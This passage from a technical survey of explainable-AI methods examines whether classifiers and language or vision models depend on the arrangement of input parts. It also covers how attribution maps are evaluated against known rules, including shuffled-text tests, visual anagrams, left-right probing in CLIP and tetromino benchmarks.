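On a data set of medical insurance costs, $\lambda$ was 0.92, so the linear surrogate, trained to imitate the network, missed 8% of the variation in the network's output. That was enough to make it less accurate at predicting the actual costs than an ordinary linear regression trained on them. The network's $R^2$ was 0.87, the regression's was 0.78, and the surrogate's was 0.67.

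Eshbaugh then trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. In that range, $\lambda$ was about 0.65 and the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the top 10% of incomes, $\lambda$ was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. The surrogate fitted the network equally well in both ranges, although the network was much less accurate for the top incomes. In the bottom 10% of incomes, $\lambda$ fell to 0.289.

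These experiments show that a user can't infer from good fidelity that the surrogate has captured why the network predicts well, or even that the network predicts well. The surrogate may still have been faithful to the network.

When testing whether a classifier depends on arrangement, the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of score. Suppose a linear surrogate receives the colour of each cell, and the score is averaged over all 12 complete tile images. D then has a linearity score of 1, and the surrogate's coefficients show that red counts only in cell 1 and blue only in cell 2. C scores 2/9, well below the $R^2$ of 2/3 that a linear surrogate achieved on masked copies of a single image. A and B each give the same output on all 12 images, so their variance is 0 and their score is undefined. Using rearranged images therefore distinguishes C from D, and both from A and B.

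## How far trained classifiers depend on arrangement

A classifier can learn to ignore order even when its task seems to require it. Suppose a developer wants a classifier like C, which accepts only a red tile directly left of a blue one, but every training image with both tiles arranges them that way. A and B fit those images as well as C does, so training could produce any of the three. A map of local evidence would omit little if the result resembled A. If it resembled B, the map would omit an interaction but nothing about arrangement.

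The most direct way to test whether a trained classifier depends on arrangement is to rearrange the parts of an input and see whether the output changes.

### Shuffled sentences

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were leading language models at the time. The tasks came from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. For each classifier, they kept only correctly classified examples, with equal numbers from both classes, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. They then shuffled one sentence in each example, either word by word or in short runs of words. In a milder test, they swapped two nouns.

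| Task | What the classifier decides | Two nouns swapped | Three-word runs shuffled | Single words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 71.8% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 85.9% | 85.2% | 75.7% |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 86.9% | 89.0% | 83.2% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 96.5% | 89.4% | 83.9% |
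| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive | 97.8% | 90.6% | 84.0% |
| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 94.3% | 95.3% | 89.4% |

Outside the grammar task, at least three quarters of the correct predictions stayed the same when all the words were shuffled. The figure for grammar was 50.7% because the classifiers labelled most shuffled sentences ungrammatical, not because they were guessing. "Ungrammatical" was already the right answer for half of the examples.

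*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reports similar behaviour in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models mostly gave shuffled examples the same labels as the originals, and they sometimes labelled a shuffled example correctly after getting the original wrong. The second finding counts against the idea that the models restore the original order before classifying, since they would then repeat the original mistake.

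Pham and colleagues also compared LIME scores for RoBERTa classifiers before and after shuffling. The average size of a word's score fell by 0.036 on the grammar task and 0.019 on RTE, but changed by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. In the tile example, the same comparison distinguishes classifiers that a single attribution cannot. After the tiles swap places, each tile still scores 0.5 for A and B, but 0 for C and D. The evidence from RoBERTa is weaker because Pham and colleagues used only examples whose predictions had stayed the same under five different shuffles. The average can also stay constant while credit moves from one word to another.

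The right answer for a shuffled sentence is often unclear. A review that contains "thrilling" is probably positive in any word order, and swapping two nouns in a review seldom reverses its sentiment, so the 97.8% for SST-2 may reflect correct behaviour. Swapping nouns in a question is more likely to change its meaning. Pham and colleagues give the example of "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?", which becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

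### Current language models

Recent results differ on how much language models depend on word order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The experiment provided models with written working for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the answers. Replacing each word with a random one reduced accuracy to at most 2.7%, while shuffling the original words left it between 62% and 90%. A version of OLMo-3.1-32B that had only been pretrained scored 78% on shuffled words, which suggests that this tolerance of shuffling comes from pretraining.

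However, the task may need little order, because the working for a solved problem usually contains the answer and the model may only have to find it. The experiment does not show that the same models could produce the working from a shuffled problem.

*The Order Effect* (2025), by contrast, found that shuffling the input almost always lowered language models' accuracy, especially when the input was long. Even reordering the options in a multiple-choice question could lower it. The correct option is the same wherever it appears in the list, so these models depended on arrangement even though the task did not require it. Masking the options in place would not reveal this dependence.

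### Texture against shape

For images, the debate began with whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

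Geirhos and colleagues also repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely mainly on either shape or texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the design on several grounds. The borrowed textures still contained contours and pieces of silhouettes. They filled the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage in networks that collect evidence from the whole image. Human participants answered by clicking on icons of the categories' outlines, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape. More generally, a preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much a network relies on either cue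 when they agree.

They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide in a three-by-three grid and about 37 in a six-by-six grid. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail but preserved edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| Observer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
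|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| Vision transformer trained on images with captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mainly on local shape. On arrangement, their results disagree less with those of Geirhos and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest, because ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy when the large pieces were out of place, whether the local evidence it used was texture or small shapes. The much bigger loss with 36 pieces may come partly from the artificial edges between them, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Some modern training methods cover or cut up parts of the training images, so networks trained with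 them may simply be more used to such edges.

People lost the least accuracy, although they can use the arrangement of an object's parts. The photographs were also easy, since most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. An observer who can use arrangement may not need it when one piece shows a recognisable ear or wheel. Accuracy on scrambled images therefore shows whether the parts alone are enough, not whether the observer would respond to arrangement if the parts were ambiguous.

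### The same patches as two different animals

Testing for that response requires images whose correct label changes when the same parts are rearranged. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made such images with an image generator in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. The two images in each pair contain the same 16 square patches, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. At each generation step, the researchers combined the changes that would make one arrangement look more like a wolf with those that would make the other look more like an elephant.

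The configural shape score is the share of 72 pairs in which a model classifies both images correctly. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A strictly orderless classifier would score 0, because it must assign both images to the same class.

| Model | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
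| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Labelled images | 5.5% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Labelled images | 2.8% |

The best of the 86 models approached human performance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts the score poorly. SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the supervised ViT-B/16 scored differently despite similar ImageNet accuracies (75.0% and 76.4%). BagNets serve as a control because some of their small windows cross the borders between patches, where the two images differ. Their low scores suggest that the differences at those borders are not enough to identify the answer.

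Doshi and colleagues also looked inside DINOv2 for the source of this ability. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. The score fell sharply when they limited attention in the middle layers to patches at most one or two steps away, but changed little when they limited it to more distant patches. So the model needed long-range comparisons to recognise the animals.

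A high score is strong evidence that a model uses arrangement, but a low score has two possible explanations. The model may ignore arrangement, or it may fail to recognise these artificial paintings in any arrangement. For ResNet-50, the internal representations support the first explanation. At every layer, the representations of two images made from the same patches were more alike than those of two images of the same animal. In EVA-CLIP's final layers, similarity depended more on the animal and hardly at all on shared patches.

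Applying the rearrangement to one of DINOv2's attribution maps did not produce the map for the other image in the pair, so a patch's attribution did not simply move with the patch. This would be expected if a patch's contribution depends on its position, but the maps for "wolf" and "elephant" could also differ for an additive, orderless classifier because they explain different classes.

### Left and right in image-text models

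CLIP and similar models turn an image and a caption into separate lists of numbers (embeddings) and score the match by their dot product. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a benchmark called ARO to argue that such models behave like bags of words. They often match the right objects but fail to distinguish "a dog to the left of a sofa" from "a sofa to the left of a dog". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh replied in 2025 that CLIP behaves this way when it compares images with text, but not within either one alone.

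The reply depends on a difference between information that researchers can decode from a model and information that the model uses in its decision. To test for the first, they train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model's output may not depend on it. For instance, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reported that networks could contain decodable shape information while making most of their decisions by texture.

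In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) applied this distinction to left and right in ten image-text models. Let $z(I)$ be the embedding of image $I$, and let $FI$ be its mirror image. They isolate the part of the embedding that changes sign when the image is mirrored:

$$z^-(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big).$$

For a caption with embedding $t$, the difference between the two scores is then

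$$t\cdot z(I) - t\cdot z(FI) = 2\,t\cdot z^-(I).$$

Any preference for a photograph over its mirror image must therefore come from $z^-$. On clean photographs of two objects, a probe on $z^-$ told left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, but the models' own scores for ordinary captions were at chance.

The information is out of reach because of the direction of the embeddings. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the average difference between the embeddings of "left" and "right" photographs, and $\delta$ the difference between the embeddings of the two captions. The average advantage of the correct caption is proportional to

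$$\Delta\mu\cdot\delta = \|\Delta\mu\|\,\|\delta\|\cos(\Delta\mu, \delta).$$

Both differences can be large and still produce no advantage if they are at right angles. In all ten models, the direction that best separated the photographs was almost at right angles to the direction that separated the captions, with a cosine between −0.08 and 0.08. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for a pair that would work better. They found one for only one model, which reached a median accuracy of 68% with it. The other nine stayed near chance.

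On other images, the information did not even reach the embedding. A vision encoder computes a list of features for each patch, then pools these lists into one, the embedding. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background and varied only their relative positions. The embedding showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but in nine models neither linear nor more flexible probes identified which object was on which side. A simple calculation on the patch features, before pooling, recovered the full relation 81% to 99% of the time.

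These models can still depend on arrangement even though their accuracy on left and right is at chance. One of them, DFN-B, scored the original photograph above its mirror image 63% of the time with the correct caption and 62% of the time when "left" and "right" were swapped in the caption. Mirroring the photograph changed the score, but swapping the word made almost no difference to how often the model preferred the original. An explanation of that score should not claim that the model checked the left-right relation, even though a probe can read the relation from the embedding.

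### When the answer does use position

Models that answer questions about images usually pass the whole grid of patch features to a language model instead of pooling them into one embedding. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five such models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. In one task, the models saw three coloured squares in a row or column and had to name the colour of the square on a given side of another. Three models answered every question correctly and a fourth answered 98% correctly, but Pixtral-12B answered only 55% correctly.

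Probes on the image features identified an object's place in the row or column almost perfectly. To test whether the models used this information, Cui and colleagues replaced the features of an image's left and right strips with features from another image, chosen so that each strip kept its colour but carried the position information of the opposite side. The models' answers changed to the colour of the square on the other side.

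Replacing the features of the squares but not those of the background around them did not reliably change the answer, so much of the positional information was in the features of the apparently empty background. A heat map over these features that highlighted only the squares would omit information on which the answer depended. The vision encoder had already mixed information from different parts of the image, so the background pixels themselves need not contain the positional information.

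*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) intervened at a later stage in one of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B, and found that its language model uses a position code to look up an object's colour. Swapping two objects' codes in the layers that perform the lookup made the model output the other object's colour, with an effectiveness of 93% to 99%.

Such interventions are stronger evidence of use than a probe, but they can also put a model into an internal state that no real image produces. Cui and colleagues therefore used natural photographs to test whether strengthening weak position signals corrects errors, as it should if the weak signals cause them. Strengthening the signals corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 13.1% for random changes of the same kind. The strength could differ for each image in these results, but gains remained when Cui and colleagues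 chose it using a separate set of images.

### What an unnatural input can show

A common objection to both shuffling and masking is that the output may change only because the input looks strange. *The Order Effect* suggests this for language models, which learn from text in its normal order. The objection is weaker when the output stays the same, since a strange input would have to leave the prediction unchanged by accident. Pham and colleagues guarded against one such accident by balancing the classes, so that a classifier that gave every shuffled input the same label would score only 50%.

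Random shuffles can still miss the most informative rearrangement. A random shuffle of "the dog bit the man" rarely produces "the man bit the dog", the rearrangement that tests whether a classifier tracks who bit whom. Noun swaps and visual anagrams are more informative because both versions can be meaningful, but they are harder to make, and an image generator may produce only a narrow range of suitable pairs.

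Changes inside a model are less informative than changes in its output. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared averaged embeddings of normal and shuffled text, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For BERT, the similarity was 0.890 after shuffling blocks of eight words and 0.724 after shuffling single words. BERT's embeddings therefore respond to word order, yet most BERT-based classifiers in the GLUE experiment kept their predictions. The result also depends on how one summarises the embeddings, since averaged embeddings from GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less.

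### Architecture, training and task

A classifier's architecture can prevent it from depending on arrangement, as in a deep averaging network, or limit that dependence to small regions, as in a BagNet. But a network with the connections needed to use arrangement does not necessarily use them. A vision transformer can compare distant patches in every layer, but the supervised ViT-B/16 recognised both animals in only 17 of 72 pairs, five more than ResNet-50.

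Training seems to matter more, although the best models on the anagrams also differ from the others in their training data. Training on repainted images made networks prefer shape over texture but barely improved their configural shape scores. Doshi and colleagues found that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images raised the measured shape preference about as much, without changing the networks. The preference can therefore rise because texture has become weaker, even if the network is no better at using the arrangement of parts.

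Adding examples that mention order does not always help either. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch, varying the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation up to 100%. Accuracy on left and right still averaged 50%. A contrastive model learns to pick out each image's caption from many others, and it can usually do this from the objects alone.

*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) added a class for invalid input and trained BERT classifiers to assign scrambled sentences to it. The classifiers became highly sensitive to word order, including on a data set they were not trained on. They therefore depend on arrangement, but they could detect scrambling without using word order to choose between the original classes.

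The task determines how much a classifier gains from arrangement. Among the GLUE tasks, word order mattered most for judging grammar. Pham and colleagues found that encouraging RoBERTa to use word order improved its performance on most of the tasks but not on film reviews, where a few strongly positive or negative words often determine the label. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial photographs. Shuffling pieces of the image hurt performance most on everyday photographs. The medical classifiers depended more on colour, and the aerial ones on texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas look much the same when their parts are rearranged.

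## Tests in which the deciding arrangement is known

Nobody knows in advance which parts or relations a classifier trained on ordinary photographs or reviews will use, so its explanations cannot be checked against a known answer. Some researchers therefore choose a rule first, generate inputs whose labels follow it, and train a classifier until it predicts the labels well. They then check whether the explanations highlight the parts that the rule depends on. Lu and Datta used this approach in their duplicate-symbol tasks.

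These tests assume that an accurate classifier has learned the intended rule, but it may have learned a different one. In Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with coloured blocks, the network without padding learned the blocks' height instead of their left-right order. Judging explanations of that network against the intended rule would have marked them wrong even if they correctly showed that it used height.

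### Making the intended feature necessary

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird photographs in which the background always matched the class. The benchmark's creators found that a network could classify accurately from the background alone, and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues used the same data to train a network that was accurate when given the background alone, the animal alone or both. An explanation that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct.

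Their own tests make the intended feature necessary for high accuracy. They first keep each image's original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a classifier that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. They then alter part of the image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. With $r = 0.5$, only the watermark predicts the label, and a classifier that ignored it would have less than one chance in $10^{43}$ of labelling at least 95% of 200 test images correctly.

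Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of bird, using a watermark, blurring, noise or a change of brightness or hue as the deciding feature. For the 70 networks with over 95% accuracy, almost all of the attribution should fall in the altered region. This also applies to the same region in unaltered images, because a missing watermark is evidence for the negative class. None of the five attribution methods consistently came close. The best, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would have placed about 40%.

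The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues say one reason is that methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily construct one.

A similar test on beer reviews examined attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions. Zhou and colleagues gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on these words, which made up 7.9% of the text. They then made position matter by matching the articles to the label in only one half of each review. When the second half was the one that matched, its articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the irrelevant articles in the first half received about 12.6%. Readers therefore could not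 tell from the attention weights which half the classifier used. The network also combined each word with its neighbours before it computed the weights, so information from an article could have reached the output through other words.

### Gradients that highlight where the evidence could have been

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested gradients on BlockMNIST, a set of images made of two blocks, one above the other. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other shows a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. The blanking result is more direct evidence than the accuracy that the networks relied on the digit.

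But the networks' input gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this "feature leakage", because the gradient for one image highlights places where other images contain the evidence. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data.

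A simple case of that data shows why. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. A classifier that adds up the first five is always right, and its gradient is 1 for all five, whichever one is nonzero. With a baseline of 0, its Shapley values give all the credit to the nonzero number. Both explanations are correct. The gradient shows that evidence in any of the five places would count, just as B's gradient was 1 in all four cells. It misleads only users who think it shows which parts decided this prediction.

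Networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs had gradients that highlighted only the digit. Such training changes the classifier, so it doesn't help explain one already in use.

For real photographs, where the rule is unknown, Shah and colleagues used a test called DiffROAR. They trained one new network on only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and another on only the $k$% with the smallest. DiffROAR is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, so a random ranking scores 0 on average. For standard ResNets on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 photographs, it was negative when $k$ was below 40, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. However, the new networks may use information that the original network ignored, so DiffROAR measures how well the pixels predict the class, which is not necessarily what the original network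 relied on.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, created a more varied set of tasks from two tetrominoes, shapes made of four equal squares. One looks like a T and the other like an L. Each image is 64 pixels wide and, in three of the four tasks, mixes a shape pattern $s$ with a background $\eta$:

$$x = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)\eta,$$

where $\alpha$ controls how clearly the shapes stand out. In the multiplicative task, the shape instead weakens the background values that it covers.

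| Task | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | T near the top left | L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | T near the top left | L near the bottom right |
| Moving shapes | T anywhere, in any of four rotations | L anywhere, in any of four rotations |
| XOR | T and L both added or both subtracted | One added, the other subtracted |

The tasks cover most of the distinctions between the tile classifiers. An additive, position-dependent classifier like D can solve the linear task, while the XOR task requires an interaction between shapes at fixed places. When the shapes move, both classes contain the same four squares, so only their relative arrangement identifies the class, as with C.

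Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each task with each of three backgrounds: independent noise, noise smoothed so that nearby pixels resemble each other, and ImageNet photographs. They trained a logistic regression on the linear task. On every task, they trained a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The table shows the models' average test accuracy.

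| Task | Model | Independent noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logistic regression | 89.7% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Linear | Perceptron | 87.9% | 100.0% | 86.2% |
| Linear | Convolutional | 90.1% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | Perceptron | 85.8% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| Multiplicative | Convolutional | 100.0% | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| Moving shapes | Perceptron | 88.9% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
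| Moving shapes | Convolutional | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| XOR | Perceptron | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| XOR | Convolutional | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The assumption about the rule is safest for XOR, because neither shape alone helps to predict the class and the networks are almost always right. It is less safe for the linear task, where a classifier can use only the top left and infer an L from a missing T. Even in XOR, a network might need only some of each shape's pixels.

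The answer key is the set of pixels $F$ that the shapes cover. For the linear and multiplicative tasks it includes both possible places. Clark and colleagues take the absolute value of each pixel's score and compare the resulting map with $F$ in three ways. Precision is the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie in $F$, counting as many pixels as $F$ contains. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to move the map's importance onto $F$, as if shifting piles of earth. Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that lies in $F$:

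$$\text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is now the score of pixel $i$.

They tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP, on images that the models classified correctly. For comparison, they scored four maps that do not use the classifier: random numbers, the image itself and the outputs of two edge-detection filters, Sobel and Laplace.

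No explanation method was best on every task. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods for both moving shapes and XOR. Clark and colleagues caution that the moving shapes stood out unusually clearly, because the networks needed a high $\alpha$ to learn that task. Explanations also differed in quality between equally usable classifiers. The convolutional network's maps were usually much better than the perceptron's for moving shapes, but the perceptron's were relatively better when the shapes stayed in place.

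### Suppressor variables and the meaning of a false positive

Most methods scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, features that are unrelated to the class on their own but help a classifier remove noise from other features. In a photograph, for example, a classifier may use the background to estimate the lighting and correct the brightness of an object.

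The simplest case has two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is unrelated noise. The classifier $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly, so $x_2$ is a suppressor. If $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the output is 1, and Shapley values with a baseline of 0 give 3 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$.

Clark and colleagues would count the −2 as a false positive because $x_2$ is unrelated to the class. But replacing $x_2$ with 0 would change the output from 1 to 3, so the score correctly shows that the classifier uses it. A doctor looking for signs of disease wants features related to the disease and could easily misread a highlighted patch of healthy tissue, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier does needs to know about that patch. The lower scores on smoothed noise therefore don't show that the explanations were less faithful. Some of the importance outside the shapes may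 correctly reflect the networks' use of the background. One could test this by changing the background, much as Shah and colleagues blanked the square pattern.

XOR also makes it harder to define a suppressor. A pixel in the T is equally likely to be raised or lowered in either class, so on its own it is as unrelated to the class as a suppressor is. Clark and colleagues count the pixel as important because the rule that generates the labels uses it.

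Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal that removes suppressors from local explanations. It starts with a linear surrogate from LIME or a similar method and computes the surrogate's output $\tilde y$ on real training examples, with more weight on those near the input. It then scores each feature by how strongly it varies with that output:

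$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples. In the two-input case, $\tilde y = x_1 - x_2 = s$. With $\lambda = 0$, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0, because $x_2$ does not vary with $s$.

Gjølbye and colleagues extend the argument to XOR with the inputs $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the class is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The classifier needs $x_3$ to cancel $d$ and compute $s_1s_2$ as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The gradient of this product with respect to the three inputs is $(s_2, s_1, s_1 - s_2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ usually gets a nonzero score. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to $s_2$, $s_1$ and 0.

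That calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, but PatternLocal estimates them near the data point being explained. If the neighbourhood is a narrow bell curve, the three inputs have nearly equal variances and almost no correlation within it, so PatternLocal returns scores proportional to the surrogate's weights, including the suppressor's. The suppressor's score was almost zero in Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation, but this result depends on the neighbourhood's width, as LIME's results do. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to show how the inputs vary together.

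On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods for XOR and moving shapes, but with moving shapes on smoothed noise it was no better than the edge detectors and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues also chose each method's settings by comparing its maps with the correct pixels on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, LIME had one and some other methods had none. A user with a real classifier has no correct pixels to tune on, so PatternLocal's advantage may be smaller in practice.

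PatternLocal was also tested on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the class depends on whether the lesions are compact or irregular. For both measures in the table, lower is better. The last two columns include only regions with an importance above 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance to lesions, full map | Importance outside lesions, full map | Distance to lesions, above 0.9 | Importance outside lesions, above 0.9 |
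|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100.0% |

PatternLocal did better than LIME in every comparison, but it outperformed the other attribution methods only on the distance measure above the high threshold. Integrated gradients did better than PatternLocal on the full map and placed less above-threshold importance outside the lesions, although the amount outside the lesions varied greatly between images. PatternLocal also needs training images in which the same position means roughly the same thing, as in standardised scans, so it is less suited to classifiers of objects whose position varies.

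### Classifiers with known formulas

Researchers can avoid the assumption about what a classifier learned by writing the classifier themselves. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas such as

$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

Each term in a formula makes a known contribution to the output, and some terms involve several features. Carmichael and Scheirer compared these contributions with the scores from LIME, SHAP and three other additive methods. SHAP was the most accurate, but the errors of all five methods grew as the formulas included more features, more interactions and more features per interaction.

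They also trained models with a known additive structure on real data. They measured error as the cosine distance between the correct and reported contributions, which is 0 when the two lists are proportional and 1 when they are at right angles. On three data sets of numerical and categorical features, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. For a convolutional network on small images of digits, the error was 0.049 for SHAP and 0.253 for LIME.

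SHAP's low errors don't mean it revealed the interactions. When a term involves several features, Carmichael and Scheirer add up those features' scores before comparing the sum with the term's contribution. For B on red-blue-empty-empty, the single term $rb$ contributes 1, so scores of 0.5 and 0.5 count as perfect, as would 0.9 and 0.1. The measure tests whether the right group of features received the right total, but the user sees only separate scores.

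### The right pixels without the rule

The image benchmarks have a similar limit, since they score a map on whether it marks the right pixels. The Laplace filter produces the same map for every classifier, so its map can't explain any of them, yet it outscored most attribution methods on two of the tasks. Of the 16 methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on XOR with the perceptron. Clark and colleagues say this is to be expected, because these methods tend to reproduce both shapes in full, and every XOR image contains both.

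Even a perfect map for XOR would not show that the classifier compares the shapes. Let $t$ be +1 if the T is added to the background and −1 if it is subtracted, and define $l$ the same way for the L. One classifier outputs the product $tl$, which solves the task, and another outputs the average $(t + l)/2$. With a baseline of 0 for both shapes, the Shapley values for the two classifiers are as follows.

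| $t$, $l$ | Output $tl$ | Scores of T and L | Output $(t+l)/2$ | Scores of T and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| +1, −1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Every score has an absolute value of 0.5. Clark and colleagues' metrics discard the signs, so the two classifiers have identical maps on all four images, even though only one compares the shapes. Keeping the signs would help a user who looked at several images, because for the product, the T's score changes sign when only the L changes. This can't happen in an additive classifier with a fixed baseline.

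Importance mass accuracy is even more lenient. A map that puts all its importance on the T and none on the L scores a perfect 1 on XOR, although the T alone does not determine the class. Clark and colleagues designed the measure to tolerate omissions because a classifier may not need every pixel. The earth mover's distance penalises this map, since half of its importance would have to move across the image.

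The same problem affects tasks that depend on arrangement. A perfect map of a moving T marks its four squares, but the same map would be perfect for a classifier that accepts any four squares. In the brain scans, a perfect map marks the lesions in both classes but doesn't show that their compactness matters. The viewer may notice the shape of a highlighted region, but that shape is equally visible in the original image.

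### Rules that a heat map cannot state

The rules of Kandinsky Patterns make this limit explicit. Müller and Holzinger define a Kandinsky figure as a square image of separate geometric objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position. A Kandinsky pattern is the set of all figures for which some statement is true. In one example, every figure has four objects in two separate pairs. The objects in each pair have the same shape, but only one pair also matches in colour.

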